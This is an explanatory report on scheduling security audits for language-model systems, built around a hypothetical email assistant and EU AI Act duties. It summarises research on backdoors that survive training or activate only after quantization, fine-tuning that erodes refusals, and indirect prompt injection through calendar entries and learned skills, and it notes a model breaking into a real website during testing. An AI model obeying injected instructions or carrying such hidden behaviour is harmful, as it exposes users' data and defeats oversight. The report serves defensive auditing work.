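Delaying an audit could make flaws harder to fix in a model than in ordinary software. A developer can delete a poisoned page from the dataset in seconds before training, but after training the page's influence is spread over the weights, and deleting the page doesn't change the model. Experiments with sleeper agents showed that further training may not remove a backdoor either.

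The more reliable remedy is to train again without the page, either from a copy of the model saved before the page was used or from the beginning. Starting again could cost hundreds of millions of dollars for a leading model, but might take an afternoon for the original email assistant, which the firm only fine-tuned, so no single ratio could describe both cases.

Comparing repair costs also leaves out the labor of finding flaws. Suppose a screening program flags 10 million of a billion documents, and a person needs one minute to check each flagged document. The checking would take about 167,000 hours, or roughly a century of full-time work for one person, and most of the flagged documents would probably be harmless. A late repair may also cost less than retraining, because the firm could remove the permission that makes the flaw dangerous, or wait if it already planned to replace the model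 next month.

Nobody seems to have measured how these costs compare. The NCSC writes that building in security from the start "will prevent costly redesigns later", but gives no figures. *Mitigating Risks in Software Development through Effective Requirements Engineering* predicts that the increase will be largest when an error has become embedded in a system's architecture, contracts or deployed data, but describes this as a judgement. A study like Menzies and colleagues' would require developers to record when each flaw entered a model, when someone found it, and how much labour and computing the repair took.

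Even if a late repair took no more work than an early one, the developer would need early records to work out what to repair.

### A full audit just before release

The best argument for a full audit just before release is that the real system doesn't exist until then. Earlier tests may use a different model, a shorter set of instructions or a simulated mailbox. An auditor who tests the release version can hash its files and link every finding to the version customers will get.

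The timing is also the main weakness of such an audit. Suppose the auditors start two weeks before the email assistant's launch and find that the model obeys instructions in calendar invitations. Finding and testing a more resistant model would take six weeks, and the sales team has already announced the launch date. The firm can delay, stop the assistant from reading invitations, or add a hastily written filter. Removing access is quick and might be the best choice, but it means dropping a feature that the firm may have advertised. The filter is easiest for the firm, but it leaves customers' mail dependent on a defence that no adaptive attacker has tried to break.

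Pressure to release also makes a release weaker evidence of security. In the earlier example, the auditor finds 80 per cent of vulnerable systems, and a clean report lowered the customer's probability of a vulnerability from 50 to 17 per cent. Suppose the customer learns only that the firm released the system after the same audit. If the firm releases half of the failing systems unrepaired, the probability drops only to 38 per cent.

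A firm can reduce this problem by deciding at the design stage which findings will stop the launch and who has the authority to stop it. It can also try attacks on prototypes, so that the final audit has fewer surprises. The NCSC recommends reviews throughout development and a formal security review before a system goes into production. That seems right, provided the schedule leaves time to act on the formal review.

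### Models at work before release

An audit at release is too late if the developer is already using the model internally. Suppose the firm's engineers use the email assistant on their own mailboxes for three months before any customer gets it. Those mailboxes receive messages from strangers and contain customers' invoices, so a thief could attack the assistant on the first day, three months before an audit scheduled for the launch.

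Developers may also give an internal model more access than a product, such as access to source code or to the machines that train other models. If the model writes code or training examples for its successor, a flaw may spread to the successor before anyone has audited either model. Harm can even begin during testing. In one outside test for OpenAI, a model broke into a real website.

Scheduling examinations by exposure therefore makes more sense. A model needs one before it first reads text that outsiders can influence, before it first has access to secrets, and before it first acts without a person's approval. For the email assistant, all three happen on the day an engineer connects the prototype to a working mailbox.

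The ETSI standard requires systems to be tested before they reach operators or end-users. On a plain reading, this covers use by a company's own staff as well as external release, because the standard counts employees as end-users and treats a company that builds a model and uses it internally as both developer and operator. RAND also includes internal operations, such as support for research and automated decisions, in its account of how organisations operate AI systems.

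### What guidance and law require, and when

The NCSC offers its principles as advice and says they are neither a checklist nor a complete framework for grading a system. They don't specifically cover reinforcement learning, a notable gap because developers of language models commonly use it.

A standard such as ETSI's is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it compulsory. Anyone who claims to meet it must test security before release (a "shall" in the standard), but using independent testers is only recommended (a "should"). A company could therefore meet the standard with its own staff as the only testers.

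RAND's *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues, 2026) is also advisory and isn't intended to replace compliance frameworks or legal advice. It divides a system's life into design, development, deployment and operation, and lists 15 families of safeguards, 11 of which it places in all four phases. This reminds readers that safeguards need continuous attention, but doesn't help them much in deciding what to examine first.

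The European Union's AI Act is binding law. The dates below come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, which includes the 2026 amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI:

| What the rules cover | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| General-purpose AI models | Duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and enforcement began on 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment | Duties apply from 2 December 2027 |
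| High-risk AI in regulated products under Annex I, such as medical devices | Duties apply from 2 August 2028 |

The strictest testing duty now in force covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning highly capable models that could cause large-scale harm. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, providers must evaluate these models, including by carrying out and documenting adversarial testing. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattack.

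The article doesn't set a date for the tests. The European Commission's *Recital 114* mentions evaluation "in particular prior to its first placing on the market", followed by continuous risk assessment, but a recital explains a law's purpose and doesn't create a duty by itself.

The Act is also unclear about models that only the developer uses. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market (reproduced in Springlex's *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*). Yet activeMind.legal's *Article 55* shows that providers must assess risks that may stem from a model's development as well as from its sale or use. A developer could argue that the exception covers a model it uses internally, but the argument is weaker if hundreds of employees rely on the model every day,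 because that is hard to describe as prototyping.

High-risk systems will have to meet the requirements for robustness and cybersecurity in Article 15. Under the amendments that the European Union adopted, a system already in use before the relevant date is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A provider that released a recruitment model in November 2027 could therefore avoid the new duties by leaving the model's design alone, even if a redesign would make it more secure.

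The amendments also let some systems meet Article 15's cybersecurity requirements by complying with the Cyber Resilience Act, a separate EU law on digital products. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) identify legal problems in both Article 15 and Article 55, so companies can't rely on the text alone to work out what they must do.

The email assistant probably falls under neither testing duty, because it isn't an obvious high-risk use and the firm didn't build the base model. Data protection law still requires the firm to protect personal data, but the full audit before release would mostly be the firm's choice.

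### Whether the guidance works

None of these documents gives measurements showing that organisations that follow it have fewer exploitable flaws. RAND ranks each safeguard by a weighted count of the listed threats it addresses. This shows how well the safeguards cover the listed threats, but not how much harm they prevent. The guide offers the ranking as a starting point and says that an organisation's own risks may differ.

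Research on particular stages doesn't fill the gap. In *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems*, Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues (2025) collected 93 threats and found that attackers most often targeted testing, the running of the finished model, training and data collection. But 55 of the threats came from research papers and only 12 from a database of AI incidents, so the result partly reflects what researchers choose to study. In *SecMLOps*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue that repairs after deployment are not enough and that security belongs in every stage, but they test their framework on only one system, which detects pedestrians.

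An experiment with planted flaws could provide better evidence. Researchers could give 20 teams the same project, with the same poisoned documents in the data and the same mistake in the permissions, and have half follow one of the guides. They could then count the flaws left in each finished system and the hours each team spent. Even a modest result would help a firm decide whether to spend its next month on data records, attack trials or a review of permissions.

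## Which changes call for a new audit

An audit result may no longer support its original claim after the system's files, permissions or data sources change, or after attackers become stronger than the ones the testers imitated. The system may still be as secure as before, but nobody has tested it under the new conditions.

Few changes invalidate every finding in an audit. If the auditors record the conditions each finding depends on, the owner can see which parts of the audit to repeat after a change.

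### Fine-tuning on harmless data

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even if nobody intends it to. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca, a public set of ordinary instructions and answers. The share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer rose from 5.5 to 31.8 per cent. For a small Llama 2 model from Meta, it rose from 0.3 to 16.1 per cent.

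Newer models have the same weakness, though it depends on the fine-tuning data. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models, using only harmless datasets. In 84 of them, the share of harmful requests that the model complied with rose by at least 10 percentage points. In the main experiment, which used seven of the models, compliance rose by that much in all 21 versions trained on Alpaca, in three of the 21 trained on maths problems (all versions of the same model), and in none of those trained on medical exam questions.

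Chance also affects how safe a model is after fine-tuning. Cao and colleagues repeated each fine-tuning run with three random seeds, and the results for the same model and data differed by up to 26 points. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, found that one small model fulfilled 73 or 82 per cent of unsafe requests depending on the seed. Scores also varied more across repeated tests of the same fine-tuned model than across repeated tests of the original. A developer therefore has to test the exact model that will go into use, more than once, even if an earlier run with the same data gave a good result.

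Other checks can miss weakened refusals. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that refusals can collapse after training on 100 harmless examples while general usefulness falls only mildly, so a firm that checks only the quality of the replies may notice nothing. Screening the training data for harmful content isn't enough either, because *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that some harmless examples weaken refusals far more than others.

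Inspecting the model's internal activity could also mislead an auditor. Cao and colleagues trained linear probes on the original models to distinguish harmful from harmless requests, then applied them unchanged to 138 fine-tuned versions. At the end of the user's request, the probes still worked almost perfectly in every version. At the last step before the answer begins, however, they missed a median of 39 per cent of harmful requests in the versions with weakened refusals. An auditor who used the probes only at the end of the request would have found nothing wrong with a version that complied with 91.7 per cent of harmful requests.

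All these experiments measured refusals of harmful requests. They are a good reason to suspect that fine-tuning also changes how well a model resists prompt injection, but the firm would have to test that directly.

### Compression to lower precision

Quantization stores each weight less precisely so that the model needs less memory. A 4-bit copy rounds each weight to one of sixteen values and is about a quarter of the size of the original. People often make such copies after downloading a model that someone else has tested.

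An attacker can publish a model that behaves well until somebody compresses it, for example by quantization. *Qu-ANTI-zation* (2021) was an early demonstration that malicious behaviour can stay inactive until a model is quantized. *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024) showed this for language models that write code. At full precision, one manipulated model wrote secure code in 82.6 per cent of tests, compared with 70.5 per cent for the original model. After quantization with a common method, the manipulated model did so in only 2.8 per cent. Its general knowledge and programming scores changed far less. *Adversarial Contrastive Learning for LLM Quantization Attacks* (2026) presents a newer version of the attack.

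The full model would have passed an audit. Comparing hashes would not help, because the user downloads the same file the auditor examined and compresses it afterwards.

Compression can also change a model's behaviour when there is no malicious intent. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested 11 compressed copies made with two popular 4-bit methods. In seven of them, refusal rates fell by 12 to 68 percentage points while output quality held steady or improved. *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026) likewise found that a model's accuracy on medical questions after compression didn't predict whether it would keep refusing harmful medical requests.

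Compression can also make a model comply with fewer jailbreak prompts. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, compared three small chat models with their compressed copies. Llama 3.2 3B complied with 45.0 per cent of jailbreak prompts at full precision and 34.8 per cent at 4 bits, though the copy also refused more harmless requests written in a similar style. A second model became more likely to continue a harmful answer when the tester supplied the answer's first few words, and the third showed no significant change. Another 4-bit format didn't change the behaviour of either affected model. Kadadekar's copies of Llama 3.2 3B, made with other programs and tested on other prompts, had refusal rates 21 and 23 percentage points lower than the original's. Knowing that a copy uses 4 bits is therefore not enough to predict even the direction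 of the change.

Kaya also shows that a few changed answers after compression are weak evidence of harm. With 8-bit copies, which are nearly identical to the originals, the verdict changed for 3 to 10 per cent of prompts, but the changes went in both directions and the overall rate barely moved. A tester should run the same prompts on both versions and compare the overall rates. Both studies used models no larger than about 7 billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently.

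### Tools, data sources and replaced parts

Giving a model a new tool can make an existing weakness dangerous. If a model follows instructions from strangers but can only write back to them, an attacker gains little. Once the model can read a calendar or send files, the same weakness may violate a security requirement, even though the weights haven't changed.

A new data source gives attackers another place to hide instructions, and existing filters may not work there. *INFUSE* (2026) tested 19 models in 41,824 attack runs, with attacks placed in material that an agent encounters during a task. Filters designed for chat conversations did poorly on these attacks. If the firm has tested its filter only on emails, it can't assume it will work on calendar entries.

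Replacing the model calls for new attack trials, even if the replacement is more capable. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a competition in which 464 people made more than 271,000 attack attempts on 13 models. The success rate ranged from 0.5 to 8.5 per cent and depended more on the model's family and training than on its capability.

A replacement model file needs checking as well. Digregorio and colleagues point out that a malicious model file can attack the computer while software loads it, runs it or trains it further. An update to the surrounding software affects code reviews but not findings about the weights. A proof about one compiled program doesn't cover the next release.

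Some agents keep learning while people use them, so they change without any update. *Appreciation Teaches Unauthorized Execution* (2026) tested personal agents of this kind. With a library of seven learned skills, one model carried out harmful injected instructions in 119 of 162 conversations, compared with 1 of 162 when the library was empty. In another test, an agent with learned skills added an outsider to a confidential chat channel all six times, while the original agent never did. An owner who orders a new audit only at each release would miss these changes. Learned skills have to be treated as part of the system, with their own limits and records.

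### Stronger attackers and more users

An audit finding can become outdated even if the system hasn't changed. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) found in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* that more capable attacker models produce more effective injections, so an attack success rate measured last year may understate how often attacks would succeed now.

Growth can matter as much, because a failure too rare to appear in a test may happen every day once enough people use the system. More customers also make the mailboxes more valuable, and a thief who expects to earn more can afford more attempts.

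### Retesting a repair

A repair is also a change, and the obvious test is to repeat the reported attack. Because a language model's answers are partly random, one attempt isn't enough. If the attack used to work one time in five, three failures in a row would happen 51 per cent of the time (0.8³) even if the repair did nothing. Fourteen failures in a row would happen less than 5 per cent of the time.

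The repair may also block only the reported attack. In early 2025, researchers disclosed that a file in a supposedly safe format for Keras models could run an attacker's code while loading. Digregorio and colleagues report that Hugging Face added detection rules for this flaw, but that other scanners on the site still missed it weeks later. Such rules detect techniques already described, so they give little protection against new ones.

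Testers can check whether a repair is too narrow by withholding some attacks from the engineers. Suppose they write 40 versions of an attack on the email assistant and give the engineers 20. If the repaired assistant resists all 20 of those but only 11 of the rest, the engineers have mostly taught it to recognise the examples they were given. Even a perfect score on the withheld attacks wouldn't show that the assistant can resist attackers who adapt, so someone who knows how the repair works should also try to get round it.

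Repairs that rely on more training need particular care. Qi and colleagues tried to prevent the damage from training on Alpaca by mixing in up to 1,000 examples of refusals. The rate of harmful answers was then 20 to 22 per cent, compared with 31.8 per cent without the refusals and 5.5 per cent for the original model, so the remedy undid less than half of the harm. Guo and colleagues, however, report that a few safety examples can restore refusals. Either could be right for a given model, so the developer has to measure the result.

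Further training changes the weights, so all the findings about the model's behaviour need to be checked again. Removing a permission keeps more of the earlier audit valid, which is a reason to prefer it if the product can work without that permission.

### The email assistant's year

In January, outside auditors examine the redesigned assistant, which has no mailbox search and runs on a base model that the firm never fine-tuned. They confirm the four steps in its assurance case. They also test a separate requirement, that no stranger can get the assistant to promise an unauthorised discount. The attackers make 200 attempts at each of 100 scenarios and succeed in two scenarios.

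In March, the firm adds a calendar tool so that the assistant can propose meetings and send invitations. Two steps of the assurance case no longer hold after this change. Employees paste parts of customers' emails into calendar entries, so a stranger who asks for a meeting may now be able to see parts of other customers' emails. The assistant can also send an invitation to someone other than the person who asked for the meeting.

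The firm could avoid most of the problem by having ordinary software give the model only a list of free half-hours, without titles or notes, and send invitations only to the person who wrote. Reviewers would then only have to read the new code. If the model can read whole entries, the firm has to depend on it to keep them private, and no code review can establish that it will.

In June, the firm fine-tunes the model on employees' old replies because customers find its style stiff. The weights may now contain traces of other people's mail, so another step no longer holds, and attack trials can't re-establish it. Fine-tuning on invented replies would preserve this step if the firm recorded how it made them. The firm needs to repeat the discount trial in either case.

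In September, someone publishes a much stronger program for writing prompt injections. The assistant hasn't changed, and the findings about its code and data still hold because they don't depend on how effective an injection is. But the discount trial's two successes in 100 scenarios came from weaker attackers, so its result is out of date again.

The table covers each change separately, on the assumption that the March version lets the model read whole calendar entries and the June version uses real replies.

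| January finding | After the calendar tool (March) | After fine-tuning (June) | After the new attack tool (September) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model receives only the current message and fixed instructions | Lapses | Stands | Stands |
| Messages go only to the sender | Lapses | Stands | Stands |
| The weights contain none of the firm's mail | Stands | Lapses | Stands |
| The files in use are the ones the auditors reviewed | Lapses for programs and instructions | Lapses for the weights | Stands |
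| Attackers get a false discount in 2 of 100 scenarios | Lapses | Lapses | Lapses |

The discount finding no longer holds once the model, its instructions or the attacker changes. The other findings depend on fewer things, so they last longer.

### Fixed dates, audits on change and continuous checks

The firm could repeat the whole audit every January, examine the affected parts after each change, or run checks continuously. The figures below are invented and assume that a full audit takes 20 working days, the March retest takes four, and the June retest takes six.

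| Schedule | What it misses | Working days in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| Every January | Anything that goes wrong between audits, such as a leak through the calendar tool for ten months | 20 |
| January, then after each change | Changes that nobody records, and stronger attackers | 30 |
| January, then continuous checks | Failures that the checks can't recognise | 56, with 10 to build the checks and half a day a week to run them |

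With yearly audits, a change made at a random time goes unaudited for six months on average. Quarterly audits would cut that to six weeks, but they would cost four times as much, and most of them would repeat work on parts that hadn't changed.

Auditing after each change is more efficient, but someone has to notice the change. If the firm runs the assistant on its own servers, a program can repeat the auditors' hash comparison every night. The comparison won't detect events like the one in September, so someone also has to follow news of attacks on similar products.

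Continuous checks could catch some of these changes. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) argues that auditors should keep estimating the risk that a deployed system is breaking its requirements. To do this, they need a measurable requirement, an estimate of each measurement's uncertainty, and a threshold at which people intervene. The paper proposes a direction for research and doesn't test whether such audits prevent harm.

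Agreeing on the requirement can be the hardest part. Vadlamani and colleagues cite COMPAS, a program used in American courts to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica judged it unfair to Black defendants and its developer disagreed, because they defined fairness differently. The requirement "No reply may contain another person's mail" is clearer, but the firm still has to decide whether a paraphrase violates it.

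A weekly check of the email assistant might send a test copy 200 attack messages drawn at random from a large collection. Suppose that 1 per cent normally succeed and that seven or more successes raise an alarm. If the messages are independent, the chance of a false alarm is 0.4 per cent each week, or about 20 per cent over a year. If fine-tuning raised the success rate to 5 per cent, the check would have an 88 per cent chance of detecting the change in the first week. If the rate only doubled to 2 per cent, that chance would be 11 per cent, and detection would typically take about six weeks. A lower threshold would catch small changes sooner but raise more false alarms. The check also measures resistance only to attacks in the collection, so it would not have revealed the effect of September's new program until somebody added that program's attacks.

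Checks on the live system depend on what it records. Foalem, Da Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications*, examined 85 open-source machine learning projects. In a sample of 340 lines of code that write to a log, 249 (73.2 per cent) recorded only debugging messages and similar information, with no measurements. Most of the others recorded training settings, accuracy or weights. Only three projects used a tool that the researchers classed as serving security and safety.

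The last figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because that class contained only two tools, both mainly for computing on private data. A company may also keep logs of its running product that don't appear in public code. Still, a log of training settings and accuracy can't show whether an assistant sent someone's invoice to a stranger. The company needs to record what the model received, which tools it used, what it sent and to whom, and which version was running. Such a log contains private mail, so the company has to protect it as carefully as the mailboxes.

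These schedules work best together, with a full audit each year to catch changes that nobody noticed. If the firm can make only one addition to its January audit, the nightly comparison of hashes is probably the best choice. It takes a few hours to set up and would have raised an alarm in both March and June.
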